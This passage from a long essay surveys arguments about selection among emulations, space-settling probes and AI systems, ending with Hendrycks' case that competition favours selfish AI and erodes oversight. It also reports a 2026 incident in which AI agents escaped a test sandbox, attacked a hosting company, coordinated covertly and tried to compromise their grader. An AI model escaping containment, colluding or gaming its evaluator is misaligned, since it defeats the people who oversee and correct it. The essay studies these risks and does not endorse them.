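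By then there are about 7,900 times as many copies and eight times as much output. Running the copies took a thousandth of output at the start and now takes all of it, so the population can no longer grow faster than output. The calculation assumes that people keep spending their income on copies, but owners of land or computers could spend theirs on other things and stay rich. The conclusion about wages is therefore firmer than the one about average income.

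The monthly doubling is Hanson's working figure, which the economist Bryan Caplan attacked in a review for Econlib (2016). Hanson argued first that some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days, which suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in weeks or months. His second argument was that if growth accelerates as much as it did when farming replaced foraging and industry replaced farming, output will double every one to four weeks. Caplan replied that zoning laws, scarce materials and hundreds of other bottlenecks would prevent this, and that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Caplan has a good case, since Hanson's second argument extrapolates from only two earlier transitions.

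However, slower growth would not protect incomes. If output didn't grow at all, the thousandfold income would fall to the minimum in ten weeks. Bottlenecks might slow copying as well, but even if copies doubled only once a year while output grew by 6% a year, incomes would reach the minimum in about 11 years. Incomes will fall that far whenever copies multiply faster than output for long enough. Bostrom adds that a government which guaranteed every emulation an income and let them copy freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

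### Which people would fill the world

Selection among emulations could be extremely fast. Suppose one emulation in a million copies itself every week, its copies do the same, and the others never copy themselves. After 20 weeks, that emulation and its copies would make up half the population. An equally rare human type with a 1% advantage would take about 35,000 years to reach the same share. Emulations would also pass on their values almost perfectly at first. The Amish have to persuade each child to stay Amish, but a new copy already has all the original's memories and values, although later experience may change them.

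According to Hanson, the winners would be capable people who accept low wages and value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed up their spread, because such people would be the most likely to repay the cost of their computers. But a lineage that made copies just to increase its numbers would grow at first and then fall behind lineages that invested carefully. In the long run the winners would maximise the return on their wealth, including what they spent on skills and leisure, and would give up "frills" that added too little to that return. Having children would usually be a poor investment, because trained adults would be so easy to copy.

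Attitudes to death would change too. Many people would refuse to make a copy that could earn a great deal of money but would more likely go broke and lose the computer it runs on. Others would compare the copy's end to forgetting a party where they drank too much, since everything from before the copying survives in the original. Hanson expects the second attitude to spread. In *The Age of Em*, short-lived copies do most of the work, starting in the morning and ending or retiring by the close of the working day.

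All this follows from free copying if some capable emulations are willing to copy themselves for low wages, nobody stops them, and copies can multiply faster than output. It doesn't depend on which kinds of mind are most efficient. The emulations that win out under these conditions are still recognisable people, hard-working and poor, who may well enjoy their lives. Bostrom's two scenarios are much bleaker because they add assumptions about efficiency.

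### Minds that hand over their functions

In Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" scenario, researchers learn to separate an emulated mind into parts and connect them to parts of other minds. A company could then rent out an excellent arithmetic module, and an emulation that uses it for its accounts would no longer need its own arithmetic. Next it might rent a language module, and eventually an executive module that studies its goals and manages its life. Modules built to a common standard work together better and are more productive, which creates pressure to standardise. An emulation that insists on doing its own thinking may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but it is less efficient than its rivals and loses out over time.

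Although nobody decides to stop being conscious, the outcome could be a society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything alive today, without a single being whose welfare matters. Bostrom compares these structures to companies and states, which are complex and powerful but which most people assume have no feelings beyond those of their members. He fears that the machines replacing biological humans would have no experiences. He does not object to the replacement itself, since he thinks a mind made of silicon could matter just as much.

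For this to happen, minds built from separate modules must outperform whole ones, and Bostrom concedes that they might not. An arithmetic module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive, so that the most efficient unit is about the size of a human mind. Suppose renting arithmetic costs 60% as much as doing it oneself, but translating between one's own thoughts and the module's format costs another 50%. Renting is then 10% more expensive, so the whole mind is more efficient. Economists use similar comparisons to explain why companies do some work themselves and buy the rest. Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that whole minds would be more efficient, because human minds may be the best design only for brains that can't copy a module or exchange large amounts of data directly.

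Hanson expects whole minds to last for a while. He assumes that brains are too complicated to reorganise, so that engineers can make only limited adjustments. Emulations might lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenthood, but he thinks they would be unlikely to lose any major human ability completely. This would hold only until someone understood brains well enough to rebuild them, or until artificial intelligence matched emulations at a competitive cost. By the calendar, that could be soon, since he extrapolates from earlier eras that the age of emulations might last a year or two. He and Bostrom could therefore both be right, about successive periods. (Hanson also assumed that emulation would arrive well before human-level artificial intelligence, which seems much less likely now than it did in 2016.)

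The scenario also requires that unconscious parts can plan and learn. If the processing that gives a mind these abilities also makes it conscious, competition can't remove consciousness and keep the abilities. A reader of Caplan's review suggested that engineers would eliminate self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson answered in the comments that nobody knows of a part of the brain responsible for self-awareness that could be removed while the rest kept working. The reader replied that people able to emulate whole brains would surely understand them far better than anyone does now. That seems fair, especially as they could experiment on unlimited copies, but they might also find that self-awareness can't be separated from intellect.

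Assadi compares traits that digital minds might lose to the feet of whales' ancestors, which disappeared when they stopped being useful. The comparison illustrates Bostrom's fear without making it more probable, because whales can swim without feet, but nobody knows whether anything can do a lawyer's work without being conscious.

### All work and no play

Bostrom's other scenario could happen even if everyone remained conscious. He suggests that much of what makes human life worth living comes from things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, music, friendship and sport. People enjoy them because the dispositions behind them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Emulations would live under different conditions, in which the fittest way of life might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" aimed at some tiny improvement in output.

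When wages are low, even a little play can threaten an emulation's survival. Suppose one emulation spends 10% of its time on play that doesn't help its work, and a copy of it has lost interest in playing. The copy produces 11% more with the same hardware. Once competition lowers pay until the copy only just covers its costs, the original can no longer pay for its computer.

This argument doesn't apply to play that improves work. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson cites research in which mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest, so workers need roughly a tenth of the working day for breaks. He expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours a day and to spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings.

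Copying could make even useful leisure rare, though. The blogger Scott Alexander describes one method in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). An employer lets one emulation take a holiday every day, makes 1,000 copies of it each morning, works the copies for 24 hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday and starts work in excellent spirits, yet 99.9% of the hours lived in this arrangement are work. Selection would preserve the memory of leisure, because it keeps the workers productive, but hardly any actual leisure.

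### Could showing off preserve play?

People were joking, dancing and decorating themselves long before contraception or factories, so Bostrom can't dismiss such habits as a product of today's evolutionary disequilibrium. Many biologists explain them as costly signals. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can afford, so it is reliable evidence of health, and peahens prefer males with impressive tails. A witty conversation or a difficult dance may similarly show intelligence or fitness that is hard to observe directly. If emulations also needed to prove their qualities to one another, play and perhaps even consciousness might survive because they were useful as signals. Bostrom thinks this is possible but gives three reasons not to count on it:

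- **Copies need no mates.** Many of nature's most extravagant displays evolved to attract a sexual partner, and emulations would reproduce without one.
- **Inspection may be cheaper.** Banks already rely more on account statements than on a customer's expensive watch. An auditor who could examine an emulation directly might certify its abilities at a fraction of the cost of a display.
- **Some displays have no value in themselves.** The Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest held ceremonies in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great wealth, and young men join gang fights to look tough. A future signal might resemble a nightingale's song, but it could as easily resemble the croak of a toad.

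Hanson's account supports the point about inspection. He expects emulations to show off less than people do now, partly because they are poorer and partly because they already know one another well. For example, an employer who has hired 10,000 copies of the same lawyer learns little from the next copy's efforts to impress.

Auditors who inspect a mind cannot certify an idea that nobody has had yet, so employers who want originality may still need candidates to demonstrate it. Doing so might remain enjoyable, which would preserve the kinds of play that resemble the job, though friendship and sport would need some other use to survive.

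### Dying out or losing ground

Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic agents* for beings that keep consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake. Other agents could outcompete them in two senses. Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and become extinct, as usually happens when one organism displaces another from its niche. Or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

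Suppose eudaemonic agents and their competitors start with equal wealth. Each month, the eudaemonic agents become 5% richer and their competitors' wealth doubles. After a year, the eudaemonic agents are 80% richer than before but own 0.04% of the total. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the competitors are using up space, energy and matter that could have supported more worthwhile lives. That judgement assumes that eudaemonic agents could otherwise have had those resources. If the competitors created most of the new wealth, and would have created none of it under other arrangements, their growth has taken little from the eudaemonic agents.

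Bostrom also doubts that agents with so small a share could protect their property for long. Biological humans would be in the same position. Hanson expects them to lose their jobs but grow richer as owners of the emulation economy. In 1994 he warned that people who didn't want to become highly copied would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". He thinks emulations would probably leave humans in peace for the same reasons that workers today don't rob pensioners. Both groups would depend on the same laws and financial system, and many of their members would know one another.

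Caplan objects in his review that emulations would have far more time than humans in which to change their minds. He calculates that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per calendar year would be about 40%, which requires about 100 generations a year. At the speed Hanson considers typical, 1,000 times that of a human, a year contains 40 generations of 25 years each, and the annual risk is 18%. That is still alarming, and a pensioner who expects to live for decades would need the risk per generation to be much lower.

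### Copies that act as one organism

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would also change how copies treat one another. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, much as worker bees do for a hive.

The simplest advantage comes from deletion. A group can save an emulation's state when it is most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Suppose that sleep, fatigue and boredom reduce a worker's average output to a third of its peak. Fresh copies then produce three times as much per hour of computing. If competition lowers the price of work until fresh copies just cover their hardware costs, a worker who insists on sleeping and staying alive earns a third of its hardware costs. Hanson likewise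 thinks that short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three, though they give up the chance to learn from their tasks.

Shulman thinks experiments could bring larger gains. A group could teach a million copies in different ways, keep the most successful, delete the rest, and repeat the process with the winners. It could also test a saved copy's loyalty exhaustively and replace each working copy before its values had time to change. In war, such a group could accept losses that would deter anyone else. A first strike that destroyed an enemy but killed 90% of the attacker's own population would horrify individuals who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could replace its losses as soon as it had new hardware.

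Enough suitable people may already exist. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone might also accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers risk their lives for their country. But someone who believes they would survive as a later copy need not be willing to die for a copy that already exists and has separate memories. The survey therefore shows only that people's views vary.

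Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Cells in a body and members of a small team often share aims closely, but members of a species or nation share them much less, which suggests that values are harder to keep alike in large groups. A group that keeps returning to one saved mind also finds it hard to learn. If copies adapt to different jobs, it may be impossible to merge what they have learned, and the best all-rounder may be worse at every job than the best specialist. He thinks property and contracts could provide most of the gains. A copy could agree before it exists to end when it can no longer pay for its hardware, just as farmers once starved if their land didn't feed them.

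Hanson's objections are strong against groups that span a civilisation, but much weaker against the idea that selection will favour copies that accept their own deletion, which he also expects. The size of these groups matters because Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create. Copies of one saved mind could staff an entire police force or army without their loyalties drifting. This would raise the risk of permanent tyranny but lower the risk that unrestrained competition destroys everything people value.

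### Would the copies be glad to exist?

Hanson argues that poor emulations could have good lives. They need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain, and poverty is less humiliating when nearly everyone is poor. He adds that productive people tend to be happier. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't threaten emulations with pain. He quotes Hanson's observation that employers in advanced industries rarely punish workers physically, which suggests that it doesn't help. Caplan answers that free workers would simply leave, and that fear of execution drove Stalin's nuclear scientists very effectively. Hanson notes elsewhere that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. His point applies to the wages an owner saves, but doesn't address the extra work an owner might get through fear.

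Assadi lists changes that could make digital minds better at their jobs, including more joy in their work and more fear of doing it badly. If the two raised output equally, competition wouldn't select for one over the other. Low wages therefore don't imply misery, but emulations earning low wages would have little means of escaping misery if fear turned out to be more productive.

The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson replied that he was making a forecast rather than a recommendation, and that wages could stay far above the cost of making emulations only if somebody prevented most of them from existing. He also argued that a person with a million copies living at subsistence is poor if each copy is counted separately, but may be rich if the copies are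 counted as one family. Hughes wanted redistribution, and regulation to slow the change if it came too fast.

Whether many poor lives are better than a few rich ones is an ethical question that no one can answer with an economic model. Asking the copies would be of limited help. In Hanson's model, emulations copy themselves only if they think the copy's life will be worth living, so each round of copying favours those who find life worth living on the least income. The copies might really be content, but almost all of them would be descended from people who had judged such lives worth living.

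## Settling space: a race for the frontier

Emulations that copied themselves freely would soon use up the hardware they could build on Earth, and any other population that kept growing would soon exhaust Earth's resources too. Space holds vastly more matter and energy. Nobody has settled another star system, so forecasts have to rest on physical limits and selection alone. In 1998, Hanson used this approach to conclude that the settlers furthest out would come to care about little except staying at the frontier, and would use up whatever helped them do it. His critics accept much of the logic, but doubt that the race would last for enough generations, or that extra speed would use enough resources, to waste most of what space contains.

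### Why expansion cannot keep up with growth

A population that grows by 1% a year for 10,000 years multiplies by

$$1.01^{10{,}000} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{43}$$

A population of eight billion would grow to about $10^{53}$. If people could reach all of the Milky Way's few hundred billion stars in that time and divided the stars' matter equally, each person would get a few billionths of a gram.

Nothing travels faster than light, so after $t$ years settlers occupy at most a sphere of radius $ct$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Its volume $V$ grows with the cube of time, and its growth rate is

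$$\frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}$$

If settlement spreads outwards at a constant speed, the volume of the settled sphere grows by 3% a year after 100 years, 1% after 300 and 0.03% after 10,000. From year 300 onwards, a population that grows by 1% a year has less space per head every year. Slower population growth only delays this decline, which starts after 30,000 years if the population grows by 0.01% a year. Even cubic growth eventually ends, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. The limit for a traveller at light speed is about 15 billion light-years.

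### Seeds, oases and the leading edge

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed, meaning any craft that can start a colony, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony that launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an oasis that no one has reached, so the first seed to land gets it. He also assumes that colonies choose their own strategies and that their descendants inherit their preferences. Finally, he assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the race has gone on long enough for selection to determine how settlers at the front behave.

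Suppose a colony waits $s$ years and then launches seeds that fly a distance $x$ at speed $v$. One generation takes $T = s + x/v$ years, and the lineage advances at an average speed of $x/T$. Let $R(s)$ be the resources the colony can spend on seeds by then, $C$ the cost of a seed, and $A$ the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. Where every target is still free, each colony founds on average

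$$G = \frac{R(s)}{C\,A}$$

new colonies. If colonies at the front could keep pace with it and still have $G$ above 1, some of them could launch a little earlier or fly a little further. They would have fewer surviving offspring, but they would pull ahead and become the new front. This stops only when the front moves at the highest speed $x/T$ that keeps $G$ from falling below 1. At that speed $G$ equals 1, so a colony that launches a trillion seeds founds, on average, one new colony.

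In a hypothetical example of this trade-off, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still flying fail every 10 light-years. A colony that waits longer can build more seeds, but its growth slows after 50 years.

| Years waited | Seeds launched | Longest trip with one expected survivor | Years per generation | Speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20 light-years | 60 | 33.3% of light speed |
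| 50 | 64 | 60 light-years | 170 | 35.3% |
| 100 | 256 | 80 light-years | 260 | 30.8% |
| 200 | 512 | 90 light-years | 380 | 23.7% |

Of these four strategies, waiting 50 years wins. Hanson proves more generally that if the risk per light-year is constant, colonists at the front never launch until local growth has begun to slow. He suggests that, for the same reason, our descendants may not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth slows.

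A colony that spends half its budget on living well launches 32 seeds, can send them only 50 light-years, and advances at 33.3% of light speed. After 100,000 years, its descendants are almost 2,000 light-years behind the frontier. If a sturdier seed design halves the risk per light-year, one seed in a million survives a trip that only one in a trillion survived before, so colonists would put up to a million times as many resources into each seed.

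### Behind the front

Most settled space eventually lies far behind the front, where a seed may find that another has already taken its oasis. Let $Q$ be the chance that the target is still free, and $U(r,t)$ the value colonists place on landing at distance $r$ from the origin at time $t$. Hanson's equation for their choices is

$$U(r,t) = \max_{x,T,v,h}\; G \, Q \, U(r+x,\,t+T)$$

where $h$ is the hardness of the seeds. A landing is valuable only because of the landings that follow from it, and the equation contains no term for enjoying an oasis.

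Hanson solves this for a wave that keeps its shape as it moves. On average, each generation falls further behind the front, waits longer before launching and has more surviving offspring. But colonists behind the front have inherited the preferences of those at the front, so they would rather chase it than build anything lasting. They refuse to stay where growth is very slow, and they are infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave. This is the extreme case of the selection for patience among investors.

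Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers use up the resources that support fast growth, but may leave starlight and gas clouds because collecting them takes too long. He thought this might explain why the sky looks unused. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found none with surrounding matter that captured even 1% of the star's light. On Hanson's model, a wave of alien settlers could have passed through the region long ago and left it looking like that. The wave should also have left mines, launchers and wrecked seeds, and there should be a wall of new settlement somewhere in the distance. He acknowledges that nothing about the sky is puzzling if expanding civilisations are very rare.

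He thinks the most serious omission may be a second, slower wave with different preferences, which could live on what the first left behind. A wave from the same origin at 79% of the first one's speed would cover half as much volume.

### The frontier in a million years

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a book chapter on life a million years from now, describes the same race mostly in words. He gives at least a 5% chance that the chapter's assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. In this scenario, life on the frontier is as hard as a wild animal's, with nothing to spare for luxuries, though he thinks the colonists could still find it happy and worthwhile.

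The chapter also describes a way to prevent the race. A strong central government that kept all colonists to one standard personality could make them expand as slowly as it liked. It would have to establish this control early, while the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, because richer and more advanced ships can then overrun anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows, the government could not catch the fastest colonists, because its ships face the same speed limit.

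Hanson also allows for colonists who stay put. A colony that launches its seeds may leave a little capital behind, and the race selects only weakly against this. The people who remain can develop the oasis, repel latecomers easily, and send seeds to deserted neighbours. If this happened even occasionally, regions far behind the front would be full of life, and what people did there would depend on habits that the race had hardly affected. The forecast is therefore much less bleak than the image of a wildfire suggests, because the front is only a thin shell around the settled region.

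### Expand first, enjoy later

In 2012 Shulman argued that settlers with good values could use the same opportunity deliberately. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians lose the race if they stop to enjoy each star, but they can expand almost exactly as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

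Their extra cost is that each probe has to carry an instruction about what to do later. A probe that can build more probes needs control software, star charts and a large technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction might add one part in a billion to that. Data storage is also a small part of the probe's mass, so the instruction might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. While the Locusts cover 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians fall behind by

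$$10^{10} \times 10^{-12} = 0.01 \text{ light-years}$$

or less than four light-days. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would matter far more.

The argument holds only if the race ends. If free resources extended forever in every direction, the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead after a trillion trillion light-years, and could surround their rivals. In the actual universe, only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable. The argument also depends on the instruction surviving copying. Shulman points out that computers can compare duplicate copies and correct errors, which makes meaningful mutations far rarer than in living things.

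Waste is also limited because the race ends, and burning a star to speed up a few probes makes sense only while many unclaimed stars lie ahead. Early on, the Eudaimonians would burn stars too, because doing so would increase the resources they eventually had for happy lives. They would do it less as unclaimed stars ran out, and they would have no reason to burn the last ones they reached. If the two civilisations ended up with equal shares and little waste, the outcome could be half as good as one in which the Eudaimonians had everything.

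Hanson agreed that this could work for settlers who controlled a large part of the initial front, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That is a good reply if the builders can write such an instruction and make the probes obey it billions of years later. The plan also fails if others can easily seize the stars once the Eudaimonians start using their resources for happiness.

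### Would altruists keep up?

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, applied similar reasoning to competition in general. Whatever people want for the distant future, they first need to survive and gain resources. There is therefore little reason to expect selection to favour the selfish over the generous among those who plan backwards from a distant goal. Christiano thinks selection favoured self-interest in the past because animals don't plan that way and their children are very inexact copies of them. Minds that could choose their successors' values would have neither limitation. He expects altruism to have much more influence in future than now, and suspects that altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they held only 1% of its resources.

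*The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik 2013) argues that this reasoning makes it plausible that altruism will survive, but Tomasik expects it to remain a minority value. Companies and states also plan strategically, and most of them have other aims. Caring about events a million years away gives altruists no obvious way to displace wealthy people who already influence governments. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years has just as much reason to be patient. Tomasik also expects selection to remove much of today's kindness, which comes from emotions rather than long-range plans. Because it is easy to construct convincing theoretical arguments for opposite conclusions, his default guess is that the far future will have roughly the same mix of egoism and altruism as today's elites.

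These doubts don't refute Shulman's argument, which requires only some Eudaimonians at the start, but they do bear on how much of the universe the Eudaimonians would get. If all serious competitors expand at nearly the same speed, their final shares will largely reflect their shares at departure, so a small altruistic minority would remain small.

### What extra speed costs

The kinetic energy of a ship of mass $m$ is $(\gamma-1)mc^2$, where $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$. The table gives this energy as a multiple of $mc^2$, the energy contained in the ship's mass.

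| Speed, as a share of light speed | Kinetic energy | Years to travel 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 1,111.1 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 1,010.1 |
| 99.9% | 21.4 | 1,001.0 |
| 99.99% | 69.7 | 1,000.1 |

On a trip of about 1,000 light years, going at 99.9% of light speed instead of 99% takes about 3.5 times the energy and saves nine years. Going at 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves less than one more year. The energy rises faster if the ship has to carry fuel for braking. Even with a perfect rocket that turns its fuel entirely into light, the ship would need about 3.2 times as much mass at launch to brake from 99.9% as from 99%, so the launch energy would rise about elevenfold.

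Nine years would make little difference to people who only wanted somewhere to live, but it could decide a race in which the first to land gets the whole star. The time saved also grows with distance. Over a billion light-years, going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light saves nine million years.

Interstellar dust and gas also limit speed, however much energy the settlers have. Dust grains hit a fast probe with explosive force, and the gas acts as a beam of radiation. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, estimates that gas would heat a cube-shaped probe one metre across to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. A metre-long cylinder with a cross-section of only one square centimetre could reach about 99.995%.

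### Long jumps and few generations

Hanson's colonists make short jumps, so selection has many generations to act on. In the invented example, colonists jumping 60 light-years at a time would take about 1,700 generations to cross the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way. In earlier work with Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg outlined a very different plan, in which a civilisation would use a small part of one solar system to send self-copying probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then send copies to the stars around it.

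That plan involves few generations. A one-in-a-million type with a 1% advantage needs well over a thousand generations to become common, and after two it would still be about one in a million. So the settlers' values on arrival would depend almost entirely on who sent the probes. Sandberg cautions that the plan was not designed for speed, and that competition might lead to other strategies. Stopping to refuel can help on very long trips, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe. A probe launched at half the speed of light can eventually reach galaxies about 4 billion light-years away, or 7.5 billion if it stops every billion years to accelerate again. Even with those stops, there would be far fewer generations than if probes hopped between neighbouring stars.

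Sandberg also models how rivals would divide their resources. Suppose a group can turn matter entirely into energy, builds probes from a fraction $f$ of its mass, and uses the rest to launch them. The probes' speed is then

$$v = c\sqrt{1-f^2}$$

Putting 14% of the mass into probes lets them travel at 99% of light speed. Putting in only 4.5% raises the speed to 99.9% but leaves less than a third as many probes. If two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins, because it can send equally heavy probes to the same places at higher speed.

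A poorer group can win if its rival is careless. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a target 200 light-years away, which it reaches in 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years to go directly. But it can arrive in 214 years if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, as the richer group should also have done.

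Sandberg concludes that gathering resources for speed alone would consume a very small share of all resources. The energy a launch needs is proportional to $\gamma-1$, while the matter available grows with the cube of the distance from home. Going from $\gamma=2$, or 87% of light speed, to $\gamma=10^8$ would take $10^8$ times the energy, but matter from a region only 464 times as wide. One solar system can supply a launch at $\gamma=2$, so the faster one would need at most about 100 million of the roughly $10^{22}$ stars within reach. He allows that the share could be larger if a route is so dangerous that settlers need enormous numbers of spare probes, or if rivals who have all reached the speed limit keep sending more probes to improve their chances of winning.

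### When rivals buy more lottery tickets

The second exception came up in a 2026 online exchange started by the computer engineer Wei Dai. One participant believed that a very small share of resources would be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so using more would not help. Wei Dai agreed that extra speed eventually stops being useful, but thought rivals could still gain by sending more colony ships and warships.

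He illustrated this with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. They burn amounts $c_A$ and $c_B$ of what they own, and divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. Player A ends up with

$$U_A = 0.5 - c_A + \frac{c_A}{c_A+c_B}$$

At A's best choice, burning a little more would win back exactly the extra amount burned, which gives $c_B/(c_A+c_B)^2 = 1$. B faces the same problem, so each burns 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what it owns, and finishes with 0.75. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy equally, each would have finished with a whole galaxy.

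The amount burned is very sensitive to the assumptions. Ten equal owners of the first galaxy would burn 90% of it between them. With two owners, if doubling one's effort improved the odds of winning by only about 7%, each would burn 5% of its share. Nobody knows which version is more realistic, because that depends on how settlers would decide a contested landing.

This model has only one round. In a longer race, settlers who have reached the edge of the accessible universe have nothing further out to win. Suppose matter is evenly spread, settlers reach the edge in $k$ equal jumps, and everyone except those in the outermost shell burns everything they have for the next jump. The share of matter burned is then $(1-1/k)^3$.

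| Jumps to the edge | Share burned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 100 | 97% |

This is the most that a purely outward race could burn. With one or two long jumps, nearly all the matter is in the last shell, and even completely reckless settlers would leave most of it unburned. With a hundred short jumps, they could burn almost all of it.

### What decides how much burns

Neither of Hanson's papers estimates what share of resources a race would destroy. Another participant in the 2026 exchange, who had previously thought Hanson was probably right, pointed this out. He put the chance that uncoordinated settlers would squander most of the galaxy's resources at about 30%, but thought we know very little about the question.

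Part of the uncertainty is how quickly settlers can use up a star. If they can only collect its light, then during a 100,000-year race across the galaxy they could use about a hundred-thousandth of the energy a star like the Sun gives off in its lifetime, and less than a hundred-millionth of the energy in its mass. Wei Dai suggested that small black holes might turn matter into energy much faster, in which case settlers could use whole stars as fuel for the race.

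Jump length also depends on engineering. One proposal is for probes that collect matter, copy themselves and improve their designs without ever stopping. Such probes would restore the many generations that Hanson's argument needs, and would waste huge amounts of matter as exhaust. A critic replied that accelerating stationary matter to nearly light speed takes so much energy that these probes might well lose to simpler ones that fly straight.

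Settlers who plan to enjoy their stars later must also be able to keep them. Hanson assumes that defending territory takes far fewer resources than invading it. In a related discussion, one writer gave this about an 80% chance of being broadly true. The writer therefore guessed that unrestrained competition with Locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value.

Sandberg warns that even a race that used few resources could do great damage if it left settlers afraid to wait. Computation needs less energy in a colder universe, so saving matter for the very distant future may yield up to $10^{30}$ times as much computation as using it now. Owners who expect an attack would have reason to use it now anyway. Settlers could avoid this by agreeing on rules, but they would have to do so before leaving, because nobody could enforce the rules once the settlers were far enough apart.

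## AI systems and the competition between their developers

AI systems already exist and spread by copying, so they require less speculation than emulations or interstellar probes. Companies replace their models every few months, drop the ones customers don't use, and imitate whatever works for their rivals. If this process favours systems that serve people well, competition will improve them. But it may also favour systems that people find hard to refuse or remove, and their developers might be unable to slow down even if they all wanted to.

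### What multiplies

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a large file of numbers called weights. A company can copy this file perfectly and run it on thousands of computers at once. Models differ from one another, each copy inherits the original's dispositions, and companies run more copies of the models that attract more customers. AI systems therefore meet the three requirements for selection in the strict sense.

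A new AI model inherits only loosely from its predecessor, because running copies of a model don't produce improved offspring. Engineers train the new model, usually with data, code and methods that worked before, and sometimes on text that earlier models wrote. Over several years, the main things that multiply are the methods of building models, which spread between companies as well as within them.

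In the Price equation, the average trait of AI systems changes through selection when customers switch models and through transmission when engineers retrain a model. Retraining changes it much faster. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to its model GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. At that pace, a variant that started at one in a million and gained 1% per update would need about 270 years to make up half of all copies. OpenAI, however, can move all its users to a different version in about a day. For the next few years, the traits of AI systems will depend much more on developers' decisions than on small advantages that compound. Competition still matters because it affects which decisions are commercially viable.

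### Why selfish systems might win

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will shape AI systems and that it will tend to make them selfish. He bases the first claim on variation, retention and differences in fitness. He expects there to be many AI agents rather than one. He also expects new agents to keep much of what earlier ones had, because developers reuse what worked, and expects the agents that are cheaper, more capable or better at winning people over to spread furthest.

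Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if its behaviour increases its own influence at people's expense, regardless of any intentions it may have. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, gives the example of an AI that helps engineers build more intelligent systems, as they asked. The new systems happen to be harder to understand, so people end up with less control.

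Competition pushes companies to reduce human oversight of their AI systems. Suppose one company has employees check every decision its AI makes, while a rival lets its AI act alone and so works faster and more cheaply. The first company must drop the checks or lose business. After enough such steps, firms depend on systems that nobody fully oversees and that would be very expensive to remove.

Hendrycks goes through the usual explanations of how altruism evolved in nature and doubts that the same mechanisms would protect people from AI systems. Animals help relatives, but an AI's closest relatives are its own copies. Animals also return favours, but that stops being worthwhile when one side has little to offer. AI systems might therefore cooperate well with each other and still treat people badly.

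In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. They also tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. All of them were copies of two models, so their behaviour resembles that of the superorganisms Shulman expected among emulations. But the agents got their dispositions from training, not by outbreeding less cooperative agents, so the incident shows that such behaviour can arise but doesn't show that selection favours it.

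### Breeding and weeding

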